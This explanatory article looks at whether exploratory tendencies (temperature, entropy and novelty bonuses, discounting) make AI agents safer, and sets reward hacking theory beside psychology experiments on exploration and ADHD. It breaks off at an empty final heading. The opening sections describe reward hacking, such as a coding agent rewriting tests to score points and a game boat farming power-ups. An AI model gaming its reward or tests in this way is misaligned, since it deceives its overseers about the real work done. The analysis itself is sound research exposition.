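# Whether a built-in tendency to explore makes AI agents safer or less predictable

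## Exploration, discounting and reward hacking explained

An AI agent is a computer program that works towards a goal by taking a series of actions, such as writing and running code, booking a trip or steering a robot. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The reward is rarely a full measure of what the developers want. For example, a coding agent might earn a point for every automatic test its program passes. Its developers want working software, but the agent can also earn the points by rewriting the tests.

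Some researchers think a tendency to explore would keep an agent from pursuing a flawed score too hard. Others expect it to make the agent erratic, accident-prone and better at finding ways to cheat. They disagree partly because "exploratory" can describe an agent that varies its choices at random, one that seeks out what it does not know, or, more loosely, one that cares little about distant rewards. These are separate settings in the mathematics, so a designer can change one without changing the others.

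### Policies, proxies and reward hacking

A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each situation. A deterministic policy gives one action per situation, while a stochastic policy gives a probability for each available action. Language models have stochastic policies because they compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, based on the text so far. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, and two rollouts of the same stochastic policy can go differently.

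The proxy reward is the score that developers train the agent on. The true reward is what they want the agent to achieve, which they can rarely write down in full. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the gap with a cleaning robot. Its owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms. The paper calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

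Proxy rewards are usually hackable. If robots can only clean each room always or never, a proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse robot above a better one. But suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.5, while the true reward gives them 1 and 1.5, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. The theorem shows that bad policies exist, but not how often training finds them, which depends largely on how an agent searches and how hard it optimizes the proxy.

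Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward by a route the designers did not intend. In one racing game, for example, a boat circled to collect power-ups and ignored the track. Over-optimization means pushing the proxy reward so high that the true reward, which typically rises with it at first, begins to fall. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

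Definitions of reward hacking vary. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, include the loss of true reward in their definition, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) applies the term only where an agent ends up with less true reward than some baseline, such as typical human driving. It helps to use "reward hacking" for the method and "over-optimization" for the result, since either can occur without the other. An agent may cheat on a few tests while its work as a whole improves, and a chatbot's answers may grow longer and worse without any single trick.

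### Random exploration

Morishita and Suzuki (2026) use restaurants to explain the basic dilemma of exploration in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*. Going back to a favorite guarantees a good meal, but trying somewhere else may turn up a better one. An agent that always takes the option it rates best is greedy. An agent that explores randomly sometimes picks another option by chance, regardless of what it could learn.

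The simplest version is epsilon-greedy choice:

with probability 1 − ε, take the best-rated option; with probability ε, pick any option at random.

Softmax choice takes the ratings into account:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

Here Q(a) is the agent's estimate of the value of option a, the sum runs over all options b, and τ is the temperature. A small τ widens the gaps between the values, so the best option gets nearly all the probability, while a large τ narrows them until all options are almost equally likely. At τ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software that offers this setting usually treats it as a special case and picks the top-scoring option, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Hauser, Fiore and colleagues (2016) use the same parameter in *Computational Psychiatry of ADHD* to describe unusually variable choices.

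Suppose an agent values option A at 1.0, option B at 0.8 and option C at 0. The rules then give these chances:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (temperature 0) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.004% |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 46% | 37% | 17% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 roughly halves the use of A and multiplies the use of C by about 4,200. Whether this is an improvement depends on how good the options actually are, which the agent's ratings can't establish because they come from the proxy.

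Suppose A is a hack with a true reward of 0, B is honest work worth its 0.8, and C is a harmless waste of time with a true reward of 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 then increases the average true reward from about 0.10 to 0.30. If C instead destroys something irreplaceable, with a true reward of −100, the average falls to about −16.5 at temperature 1 but barely changes at temperature 0.1. Even a true reward of about −1.2 for C would cancel the whole gain from choosing A less often. Agents also make many choices in a rollout, which increases the chance of taking C at least once. Over ten choices like this one, that chance is 84% at temperature 1 and 0.04% at temperature 0.1.

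Epsilon-greedy choice does badly by this measure. In the table, it takes A more often than softmax choice at temperature 0.1 does, so it protects less against a hack. Yet it also takes C about 800 times as often, because its random picks ignore the ratings.

The effect of a given temperature depends on the scale of the values. If all three values were ten times larger, a temperature of 1 would produce the 88/12 split. In a language model, the formula is applied to tokens, and the model's raw token scores replace Q. Those scores are not estimates of how well a plan will turn out. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes temperature as the most basic form of exploration in language-model training and notes that it does not systematically encourage deep exploration. A model at high temperature can keep rewording the same plan without trying a different one.

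Developers can also reward spread directly. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ P(a) log P(a)

With natural logarithms, the entropy in the example is 0 for the greedy agent, 0.37 at temperature 0.1 and 1.03 at temperature 1, against a maximum of 1.10 for an even three-way draw. An entropy bonus adds λH to the reward during training, where H is the entropy and λ sets the bonus's weight. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) explains that an agent that finds a fairly good action early may reinforce it until it never samples a better one, and that the bonus keeps the agent trying alternatives. For a single choice, the policy that maximizes average value plus λH is exactly softmax choice at temperature λ. The bonus therefore counts as random exploration, since it rewards randomness for its own sake. It pulls the policy towards an even draw over all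 options, which has a mild effect with three options but a stronger one with a hundred thousand tokens, most of them wrong.

Randomness can also spread around something better than an even draw. A reference policy is a trusted pattern of behavior, such as what people usually do, and developers can penalize an agent for straying from it. Wang and colleagues give the form common in language-model training:

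maximize average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy weights each option by its reference probability times exp(Q/β). Suppose careful people in the agent's place would choose A 10% of the time, C once in ten thousand times and B otherwise. With β = 1, the agent picks A about 12% of the time, B 88% and C 0.004%. It picks A far less often than softmax choice at temperature 1 does. This works only if the reference policy itself avoids A and C. Quantilizers, agents that pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of what a reference policy would do, use a related idea.

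### Directed exploration

A directed explorer chooses an option because its outcome is uncertain and trying it would provide information. In *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) trace the distinction between directed and undirected methods to Sebastian Thrun's 1992 work, and classify both epsilon-greedy and softmax choice as undirected.

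One common device is a novelty bonus, extra reward for what the agent has seldom met. *ExTra* (2019) gives a version that counts visits:

bonus = c ÷ √n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in situation s, and c sets the size of the bonus. Return to the three options, and suppose the agent has tried A and B a hundred times each and C only four times. With c = 3 the bonuses are 0.3, 0.3 and 1.5, which brings the totals to 1.3 for A, 1.1 for B and 1.5 for C. A greedy agent now takes C, and takes it with certainty. If its estimate of C stays at 0 after two more tries, the total for C drops to about 1.2 and the agent goes back to A.

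The directed agent's choices involve no randomness, and in practice it behaves very differently from an agent that explores randomly. A high-temperature agent takes C now and then for as long as it runs, and Amin and colleagues warn that random exploration can select the same unsafe action repeatedly. The directed agent tries C right away and mostly stops once it has learned enough. This is better if C is a small, recoverable mistake, but worse if a single try does the damage, because the agent's lack of experience with C is what leads it to try C.

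An information bonus is based directly on uncertainty rather than on a count of visits. The agent adds kσ to each option's value, where σ is its uncertainty about that value and k is the weight it gives to learning more. Visit counts are easy to compute but sometimes reflect uncertainty poorly. A screen of random static looks new at every glance but contains nothing to learn, so an agent rewarded for novelty may watch it indefinitely. Amin and colleagues describe an early remedy by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who rewarded agents for reaching situations that were hard to predict but learnable.

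The pieces fit into a single rule. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, modeled people choosing among three options, and one of their models, in the notation used above, scores each option as

V = Q + kσ + ηN

where N is 1 for an option the person has never sampled and 0 otherwise, and η is the size of the novelty bonus. The probability of choosing an option is then

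P = (1 − ε) × softmax(V/τ) + ε/3

The parameters k and η set directed exploration, while τ and ε set random exploration. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex* also uses separate parameters for the information bonus and the decision noise. To help tell the two kinds of exploration apart in behavior, Dubois and colleagues showed people each set of options twice, because a directed explorer should make the same choice both times and a random one often will not.

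### Discounting

Steep discounting is not exploration at all. It changes what the agent values and leaves the manner of choosing alone. A reinforcement learner adds up its future rewards with weights that shrink over time:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 in ten steps. At γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 1.81, so the agent waits. At γ = 0.9, it is worth about 0.70, so the agent takes the 1. The discount weights on all steps add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so the agent looks ahead roughly 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 10 steps at γ = 0.9. In both cases the agent can be perfectly greedy, with no preference for novelty.

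Steep discounting and high temperature are easy to confuse because either may lead an agent to take the smaller, earlier reward on a single trial. Over many trials, the steep discounter takes it every time, while the high-temperature agent takes it only some of the time. Hauser and colleagues note that the two traits also tend to occur together in people. They affect safety differently, though. A low discount factor reduces the value an agent places on the rewards of long plans, but it doesn't stop the agent from taking a hack that gives an immediate reward.

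### Training and deployment

An agent can explore during training, after deployment, or both. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common practice in which developers train a softmax policy and then deploy its greedy version, which always takes the most probable action. Such an agent may explore a great deal during training, but it stops exploring once deployed.

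During training, exploration determines which behaviors the agent tries, and so which ones the reward can strengthen. If the agent stumbles on a way to rewrite the tests and the proxy reward favors it, the trained policy may do it reliably, even at temperature zero. In deployment, exploration affects what the agent does to real files and customers. A designer who wants fewer hacks might therefore want different amounts of randomness in training and deployment.

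The settings also differ in how easily a designer can undo them. A finished language model's temperature can be reset by changing one number. An entropy or novelty bonus can be removed after training, but its influence on what the agent learned remains. The discount factor is the hardest to undo, because the agent learned its value estimates under that factor, and changing them generally means training again.

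### Two senses of "predictable"

The worry that exploration makes agents less predictable also has two meanings. In one, an agent is predictable if it does the same thing each time. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) measures this kind of predictability by the entropy per step of an agent's path. At the minimum, the agent follows one path over and over. Randomness reduces this kind of predictability almost by definition. In the three-option example, two runs match 79% of the time at temperature 0.1 and 38% of the time at temperature 1.

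In the other sense, an agent is predictable if people know what it may do and how often each outcome will occur. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) deals with forecasts of outcomes such as safety and performance, rather than of every act, and uses a biased coin to show their limit. Someone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time has the best possible forecast but will still be wrong about many single tosses. Similarly, if an agent runs at temperature 1 and its option values are known, no one can be sure of its next action, but anyone can calculate that it will choose C about 17% of the time.

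Conversely, a greedy agent in an unfamiliar situation will do the same thing every time, but its designers may have no idea what that thing is. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in its measurements. It scores run-to-run variation on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. The paper reserves the word "predictability" for how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. An agent can still cause a disaster when the spread of its actions is known. The paper leaves safety out of its overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would look fine on average.

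Researchers hold four broad views on whether to build such tendencies into agents. Some argue that randomness, especially around a trusted reference policy, limits how far an agent can push a flawed proxy. Others would make knowledge itself the goal, so that the agent has less to gain from faking its results. Others favor short time horizons, because an agent that barely values the distant future has little use for long and dangerous plans. Critics of all exploratory designs object that exploring means doing things whose effects the agent does not yet know, and that some of those effects are irreversible.

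## How exploration-heavy and impatient people behave in experiments

People differ in traits that a designer would have to choose for an AI agent. Some vary their choices more than others or seek out unfamiliar options, and some care far less about next month than about today. Computational psychiatry, which describes mental disorders with mathematical models of learning and choice, measures these differences. Much of its work on exploration concerns attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a developmental condition marked by inattention, hyperactivity and impulsivity. The findings may not carry over to machines, but they show how such tendencies affect a person's results and how easily researchers can mistake one tendency for another.

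### From choices to parameters

In a typical experiment, someone makes several hundred choices for small rewards. The researcher assumes that the person keeps an estimate Q of each option's value and corrects it after every outcome:

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q)

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0.5, a payout of 1 raises an option's estimate from 0.4 to 0.7. The softmax rule then turns the estimates into a probability of choosing each option. A computer searches for the learning rate and temperature that make the person's actual choices most probable under the model.

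Suppose the model assigns values of 0.7 and 0.3 to two slot machines. Someone who plays the better machine 80% of the time has a fitted temperature of about 0.29, compared with about 0.99 for someone who plays it 60% of the time. *A Primer on Foraging and the Explore/Exploit Trade-Off for Psychiatry Research* (Addicott, Pearson and colleagues, 2017) describes a common way to label single choices as well. Choosing the option with the highest expected value counts as exploiting, and any other choice counts as exploring.

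Most of these data come from bandit tasks, in which people choose repeatedly among several slot machines. The payoffs often drift, so a machine that was poor earlier may now be the best. The primer covers one comparison in which humans and macaques both explored about 25% of the time in a task with four machines, though the humans remembered past payoffs for longer.

Ordinary bandit tasks measure an information bonus poorly. People mostly play the machines they like, so the machines they know least about tend to be the ones they rate lowest, and it is hard to tell whether someone who picks one wants information or has made a mistake. Sadeghiyeh, Wang and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* by using the Horizon Task, which dictates the first four plays of each game between two machines, either two plays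 each or three and one. The player then has one free choice or six. Information is useless when only one choice remains, so a player who picks the less-played machine more often with six choices left than with one is exploring deliberately. After two plays each, neither machine offers more information than the other, so a player who picks the lower-paying machine more often with six choices left than with one is exploring randomly. Errors that are equally common in long and short games count as neither kind of exploration.

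To measure impatience, researchers ask people to choose between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They usually fit a hyperbolic curve, which differs in shape from the discounting with γ in reinforcement learning:

V = M ÷ (1 + κD)

V is the present value of a sum M that arrives in D days, and κ is the discount rate. Someone who chooses $55 today over $75 in 61 days has a κ above 0.006. If the same person would wait 13 days for $35 rather than take $15 now, their κ is below 0.103. Further questions narrow the range. Among the students Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested, κ ranged from 0.0004 to 0.25. For the most patient student, a sum loses half its value after a delay of nearly seven years, compared with four days for the most impatient.

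### ADHD as a high temperature

Hauser and colleagues trace the variable behavior of people with ADHD to low neural gain, the degree to which brain circuits amplify strong signals over weak ones. High gain keeps behavior steady by making the leading option stand out, whereas low gain leaves the options nearly equal, so a small disturbance can change the choice. In the softmax formula, low gain acts like a high temperature.

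The account covers more than choices between rewards. In a standard attention test, people respond to targets and hold back for everything else. Patients with ADHD miss more targets and also respond more often when they shouldn't. Being quicker to respond would reduce the first error but increase the second, so it can't explain both. When Hauser and colleagues simulated the test, lowering the gain made the model's responses more variable and similar to those of patients. Their paper is theoretical and had no participants of its own. Its evidence on temperature comes largely from an earlier study by the same group, in which a higher temperature explained the choices of adolescents with ADHD better than impaired learning did.

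Addicott, Pearson and colleagues (2021), in *Attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and the explore/exploit trade-off*, had 26 adults with ADHD and 23 without play a six-machine bandit task on three separate days. The adults with ADHD more often passed over the machine with the highest expected payoff, and they earned fewer points on all three days. Across both groups, people with more hyperactive symptoms explored more. The samples are small, and the three sessions are not independent tests because the same people took part in each. Still, the lower earnings suggest that the extra exploration yielded little useful information. Addicott and colleagues suspect that the participants with ADHD tracked the machines' values less closely and had trouble suppressing actions that brought little or no reward.

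Another experiment suggests a different explanation, a taste for novelty. In *A neurocomputational account of reward and novelty processing and effects of psychostimulants*, Sethi, Voon and colleagues (2018) had 30 adults with ADHD and 30 matched controls choose among three landscape pictures, each with a fixed chance of paying £1. On a quarter of trials, a new picture replaced one of the three. Participants had seen half of the pictures before the game, but choosing an unfamiliar newcomer brought no more money on average, and no more information, than choosing a familiar one. Off medication, the adults with ADHD chose unfamiliar pictures more often than the controls did and won less, £86.30 against £91.80 on average. Those who stayed longest with unfamiliar pictures tended to do worse. A model fitted to the choices also gave the ADHD group a lower learning rate, so a taste for novelty was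 not the only difference between the groups.

### Which kind of exploration goes with impulsivity

The largest study to separate the kinds of exploration is a registered report, so the journal accepted its hypotheses and analysis plan before the researchers had the results. In *Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (Dubois and Hauser, 2022), 580 people played an online game in which they picked apples from three trees and tried to get large ones. Before each game, players saw three earlier apples from some trees, one from others and none from the rest. Some games included a tree whose sample apple was plainly small.

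The poor tree is key to the design because players who follow value have no reason to choose it, and those who seek novelty prefer the tree with no sample. The people who choose it mostly do so without regard to anything they know, which Dubois and Hauser call value-free random exploration. It corresponds to the random choices that an epsilon-greedy agent makes with probability ε. They compare it to ordering spinach ice cream after having disliked it once.

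Players had either one pick per game or six. When they had six, they picked the best-looking tree first 42% of the time, compared with 52% when they had only one. They picked the novel tree more often (46%, up from 37%), and also the poor tree (5.0%, up from 3.9%). Their first pick earned less than the single pick in a one-pick game, but their six picks earned more on average, so exploring was worthwhile, whether they began with the novel tree or the poor one.

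The players also filled in nine questionnaires on impulsivity, ADHD symptoms, anxiety, depression and related traits. Dubois and Hauser sorted the answers into three groups of symptoms and correlated each with the fitted parameters:

| Symptoms | Value-free random exploration (ε) | Novelty bonus (η) | Uncertainty about untried trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsivity | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| Anxiety and depression | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
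| Distress at uncertainty | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Only the 0.26 and 0.14 values remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Impulsive people therefore explored more at random but showed no particular preference for novelty or uncertainty. The link between impulsivity and random exploration was strongest for the part of the impulsivity questionnaire on acting without thinking.

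The link is weak, however. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in ε, and adjusting for age and IQ reduces the correlation to 0.20. For the standard impulsivity questionnaire alone, the correlation is 0.17, or 0.12 after adjustment. An association this small can show up reliably among hundreds of people but is of little use for predicting any one person's ε.

Impulsive players picked the poor tree more often in both short and long games. Exploring can't help in a short game, where players get only one pick, so this looks more like noise than strategy. But players in general raised ε when they had six picks, which careless clicking alone would not explain. Dubois and Hauser suggest that random exploration is a shortcut that takes little mental effort, because it doesn't require remembering what each option is worth, and that it can protect people whose prior beliefs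 are wrong.

Dubois, Bowler and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth*, found a similar pattern in 97 London schoolchildren aged about 9 to 17. Younger children and those with more ADHD symptoms relied more on value-free random exploration. The correlation with symptoms was again about 0.26.

These results seem to conflict with those of Sethi and colleagues, whose participants with ADHD did favor novelty. But Sethi's group had clinical diagnoses, while the registered report measured traits in the general public. "Novel" also meant different things in the two studies. The novel tree was the one the player had no information about, whereas the novel pictures were ones the participant hadn't seen. For impulsivity as a general trait, the registered report is the better guide because it is larger and preregistered, and its results point to randomness rather than novelty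 seeking. It leaves open whether people with diagnosed ADHD are also drawn to new sights for their own sake.

### Foraging and the benefits of leaving early

Exploring more doesn't always reduce people's rewards. In a foraging task, a person gathers from a patch that gradually runs out, and they have to decide when to move on. They collect nothing while traveling to a fresh patch. According to the marginal value theorem, a result from ecology, the forager should leave when the current patch's yield falls to the average rate for the whole environment.

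If bushes yield 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 berries in successive seconds and are a two-second walk apart, it is best to leave each bush after three seconds, which yields 24 berries every five seconds, or 4.8 a second. Staying for all five seconds lowers the rate to 4.3, and leaving after one second lowers it to 3.3. If the walk takes eight seconds, it is best to stay for four. An urge to move on therefore helps only people who would otherwise stay too long, and only if it doesn't make them leave much too early.

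In *Attention deficits linked with proclivity to explore while foraging* (Proceedings of the Royal Society B, 2024), Barack, Ludwig and colleagues ran a preregistered online foraging task. Participants chose on each trial whether to keep collecting from a shrinking patch or spend time replenishing it. There were 457 participants, according to Scimex's *Could ADHD have evolved because it makes us better explorers?*. They left sooner when travel times were short, as the theory predicts. Those who screened positive for ADHD on a questionnaire left significantly sooner than the rest and collected rewards at a higher rate.

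The early leavers earned more, so the others were presumably staying too long. Leaving early might have hurt people in a task where most left too soon. *A review on exploration-exploitation trade-off in psychiatric disorders* (2025) describes a somewhat similar result in a study of gamblers. People who gambled weekly did worse than those who gambled yearly on both a bandit task and a foraging task, and people with stronger gambling beliefs tended to leave patches too soon.

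The evidence from Barack and colleagues is also limited because a positive screen is not a diagnosis. PsyPost's *Individuals with ADHD may be better at foraging* notes that the task was very short and took little effort, while exploring in real life can take skill and have real drawbacks. Leaving early on average could also come from a lower threshold for moving on or from randomness in the timing. Steep discounting is an unlikely cause, because a forager who travels gives up berries now to get more later, so an impatient one should stay too long.

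Less attentive children also seem to search more widely. Van den Driessche, Chevrier and colleagues (2019), in *Lower Attentional Skills predict increased exploratory foraging patterns*, found that children with higher scores on an ADHD questionnaire made longer jumps between successive items, both in a visual search and in a search by meaning. Hauser and colleagues cite simulations in which groups foraged best and survived longest when 5% of their members behaved as though they had ADHD. The group can use what a few explorers discover even if those explorers do worse.

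### Impatience and exploration as separate traits

In theory, steep discounting should reduce directed exploration. The benefits of information come later, so a person who cares little about the future has less reason to seek it. Random exploration should be unaffected, because in most models the temperature, which sets how random choices are, doesn't depend on the discount rate.

Sadeghiyeh and colleagues tested whether impatience was related to directed and random exploration in 82 students at the University of Arizona, using the Horizon Task and a 27-question test of choices between sooner and later rewards. To encourage honest answers, they paid out one choice to about a quarter of the participants. Students who discounted delayed rewards more steeply showed less directed exploration, with a correlation of −0.30. The correlation between discounting and random exploration was only 0.04.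 The study gives designers no evidence that impatience and exploration go together as a single "impulsive" quality.

Directed exploration in this task is the preference for the less-known machine in long games, with six choices left, minus the same preference in short games, with one choice left. Steep discounters scored low because they tended to prefer the less-known machine in short games, where the information was worthless (correlation 0.35). In long games, steep discounting had almost no correlation with that preference (−0.01). Sadeghiyeh and colleagues suggest that impatient people also like risk, and that the less-known machine is the riskier one. In long games, a weaker interest in information might then cancel out the taste for risk. The study didn't measure attitudes to risk, so this explanation remains a guess.

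The students also showed little directed exploration. They chose the less-known machine 51% of the time in short games and 55% in long ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 82 people, the observed correlation of 0.04 between discounting and random exploration is compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.25.

Steep discounters chose the lower-paying machine somewhat more often overall, with correlations of 0.22 in short games and 0.27 in long ones, though the short-game correlation fell just short of significance. This helps explain why Hauser and colleagues reported that high temperatures and steep discounting go together. Steep discounters made noisier choices throughout, but they didn't add noise when exploring could be useful. A fitted temperature includes both the constant noise and any added noise, while the Horizon Task counts only the added noise as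 exploration.

Careless answers can also look like impatience. Most delay questionnaires ask about offers where waiting is the better deal, so a careless person will take the immediate money too often. In a paper on ADHD symptoms and inconsistent choices about delay, Gabrieli-Seri, Ert and Pollak (2022) added offers where waiting earned little extra, such as $30 today or $35 in 80 days. If people with more ADHD symptoms were simply impatient, they should do well on these offers by taking the immediate money.

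The analysis covered 175 online workers in the first experiment and 86 in the second. When waiting was well rewarded, people with more symptoms waited less, as in earlier research. When it was poorly rewarded, those with the most symptoms waited more often than people with moderate symptoms. They were also less consistent on both sets of offers, and in the first experiment symptoms explained about a third of the variation in consistency.

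The evidence is weaker for the offers where waiting paid badly. Neither experiment showed a linear relationship there, only a curve that fell and then rose as symptoms increased. In the first experiment, the effect on choices was no longer significant when the researchers included 23 people they had excluded for finishing suspiciously fast. The finding on consistency is more robust, and it means that some of the steep discounting that psychologists attribute to people with ADHD may really be a high temperature.

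### Drugs that shift exploration

Drug studies come closest to engineering these tendencies in people, because researchers can compare behavior with and without the drug. Several have used stimulants such as methylphenidate, a common ADHD medication that raises dopamine and noradrenaline, two chemical messengers in the brain. If ADHD involved a high temperature, meaning more random choices, and the drug lowered it, people taking the drug should explore less and earn more.

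Addicott and colleagues saw neither change in their bandit study. Sethi and colleagues tested everyone once on a stimulant and once on a placebo, and neither the participants nor the experimenter testing them knew which was which. Compared with its effect on controls, the stimulant increased the ADHD group's winnings, sped up their learning from rewards and helped them tell good novel pictures from bad ones, which is more useful than a general loss of interest in novelty. *Selective enhancement of cost sensitivity by methylphenidate in adult ADHD* reports a larger trial of 61 adults with ADHD and 63 controls, who accepted or rejected offers with learned costs and benefits. Methylphenidate selectively increased their sensitivity to costs. In the models, cost sensitivity and learning speed are separate from temperature, although either could make someone's choices look less random.

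Changing noradrenaline function may be a more specific way to control exploration. Dubois and Hauser report that in their group's earlier experiments, it affected only value-free random exploration, and changing dopamine function did not affect that kind of exploration.

The effects of dopamine vary much more from study to study. In Parkinson's disease, the brain loses cells that produce dopamine, and the drug levodopa partly makes up for the loss. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* describes a game in which players could click new tiles or return to ones they knew. Patients off medication returned to a known tile in only 3% of choices, compared with 16% for patients on medication and 26% for healthy controls. About a third of the unmedicated patients never returned to a known tile. The unmedicated patients explored far too much, but their choices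 were no more random than those of the other groups.

More dopamine meant less exploration in that game, but other studies found the opposite. Addicott and colleagues' primer describes mice with raised dopamine levels that explored more and worked harder without getting more food. It also describes a trial of tolcapone, a drug that slows the breakdown of dopamine. Tolcapone increased exploratory choices only in people with one version of the gene for the enzyme it blocks, a version linked to higher baseline dopamine. An early finding that linked this version itself to more exploration failed to replicate. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras, in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, found genetic links to both kinds of exploration, so dopamine doesn't appear to control just one.

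Drugs that change exploration may have other effects too. Among young Parkinson's patients who had not previously taken medication, drugs that imitate dopamine raised novelty-seeking and improved learning from rewards but interfered with learning from punishment, according to the 2025 review. In another study it covers, patients who had developed impulsive and compulsive behavior chose novel options more than other patients did, whether on or off medication. A low dose of ketamine, which researchers used to imitate psychosis, made people slower to start relying on what they had learned as their confidence grew. Exploration rose in that case because participants relied less on their own knowledge, and there was no sign that they had become more curious.

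### How consistent the findings are

*A review on exploration-exploitation trade-off in psychiatric disorders* covers 46 studies comparing 2,468 patients with 1,881 healthy controls. It concludes that people with ADHD explore too much and do it inefficiently. The ADHD studies it discusses agree, but there are only three, and two are from Hauser's group. Its search ended in April 2023, before Barack and colleagues published a foraging result that suggests the opposite about efficiency.

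Results for other conditions are more mixed. In studies of schizophrenia, patients mostly switched between options too often, which one team attributed to random exploration. Another team found patients reluctant to try options that might have been better. People with gambling disorder showed less directed exploration than controls. Smokers explored less than non-smokers, while people addicted to methamphetamine switched too much. In one study, more anxious people explored more overall, but uncertainty drove less of their exploration. Averaging such results into a single exploration score would hide shifts in opposite directions.

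The review uses the term "exploration" inconsistently. The reviewers attribute excessive exploration to Parkinson's disease in one passage and excessive exploitation in another. This is partly because the studies measured different things. Only 15 used bandit tasks and 5 used foraging tasks. About 25 others used card games or tasks in which the rewarded option changes without warning, where switching may reflect exploration, poor learning or a strong reaction to losses. For some studies, the reviewers inferred exploration from how often people switched, and they acknowledge that some measures mix several processes. The agreement on ADHD is therefore encouraging but weak evidence.

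### What a high temperature can hide

The main caveat for nearly every study that reports a temperature is that the fit measures how often a person departs from the choice the model favors, but can't by itself explain why.

Three people could each play the better of the two machines, rated 0.7 and 0.3, on 80% of trials for different reasons. The first chooses by the softmax rule. The second picks the better machine when paying attention but guesses on 40% of trials, and half of those guesses are right. The third makes no random choices but learns faster than the model assumes, and therefore already prefers the other machine on 20% of trials. All three get a fitted temperature of 0.29, though the second is inattentive and the third looks random only because the model assumes the wrong learning speed.

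Better experiments can tell the softmax chooser from the inattentive player by varying the gap between the machines. If the gap doubles, the softmax chooser should play the better machine 94% of the time, while the inattentive player stays at 80%. Dubois and Hauser's game includes a poor tree for the same reason, since a chooser guided by value should almost never pick it. But a person who clicks without looking will sometimes pick it too, so the game separates ε from temperature more easily than it separates deliberate random exploration from lapses of attention. This is a particular problem in studies of ADHD, because lapses of attention are among its symptoms.

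Indifference to reward can also look like a tendency to explore. A person who cares half as much about every reward looks exactly like one whose temperature has doubled. *How does apathy impact exploration-exploitation decision-making in older patients with neurocognitive disorders?* reports that apathetic patients explored more than other patients by this kind of measure, took longer to respond and made worse decisions. Apathy is close to the opposite of curiosity, and the study's discussion links the results to slowness, limited interest and difficulty making choices.

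Even where the noise is real, it may not be a fixed trait. In *Exploring the steps of learning* (Katabi and Shahar, 2024), 28 students with ADHD and 26 without looked for a cartoon puppy by choosing a house, then a door, then a chest. The students with ADHD chose more noisily only when picking the house. When the gap in value between the two houses widened by 0.5, the controls' accuracy rose by 22.6%, compared with 1.8% in the ADHD group. The two groups performed about equally well when choosing the door and the chest, which were closer to the reward. If ADHD simply meant a high temperature, the ADHD group's choices should have been noisier at those steps too.

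## The case that randomness limits over-optimization

The case for randomness is that an agent that always takes the option with the highest proxy reward tends to choose one the proxy overrates. A proxy overrates some options and underrates others, and the overrated ones are more likely to score highest. An agent that picks at random among several high-scoring options gives up some proxy reward but chooses the most overrated ones less often.

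This trade helps when a few options have huge proxy scores and little real worth, but hurts when the errors are modest and similar in size across all options. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans whose true rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy adds an independent error with the same standard deviation to each. The top-scoring plan has a proxy reward of about 4.6 and, on average, a true reward of about 2.3. A plan drawn at random from the 100 best-scoring ones has an average true reward of only about 1.2, so randomness makes this agent worse. If one of the plans is instead a hack with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 0, an agent that picks the top-scoring plan gets 0. An agent that draws from the top 100 picks the hack only 1% of the time and still averages about 1.2.

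### How the true reward rises and then falls

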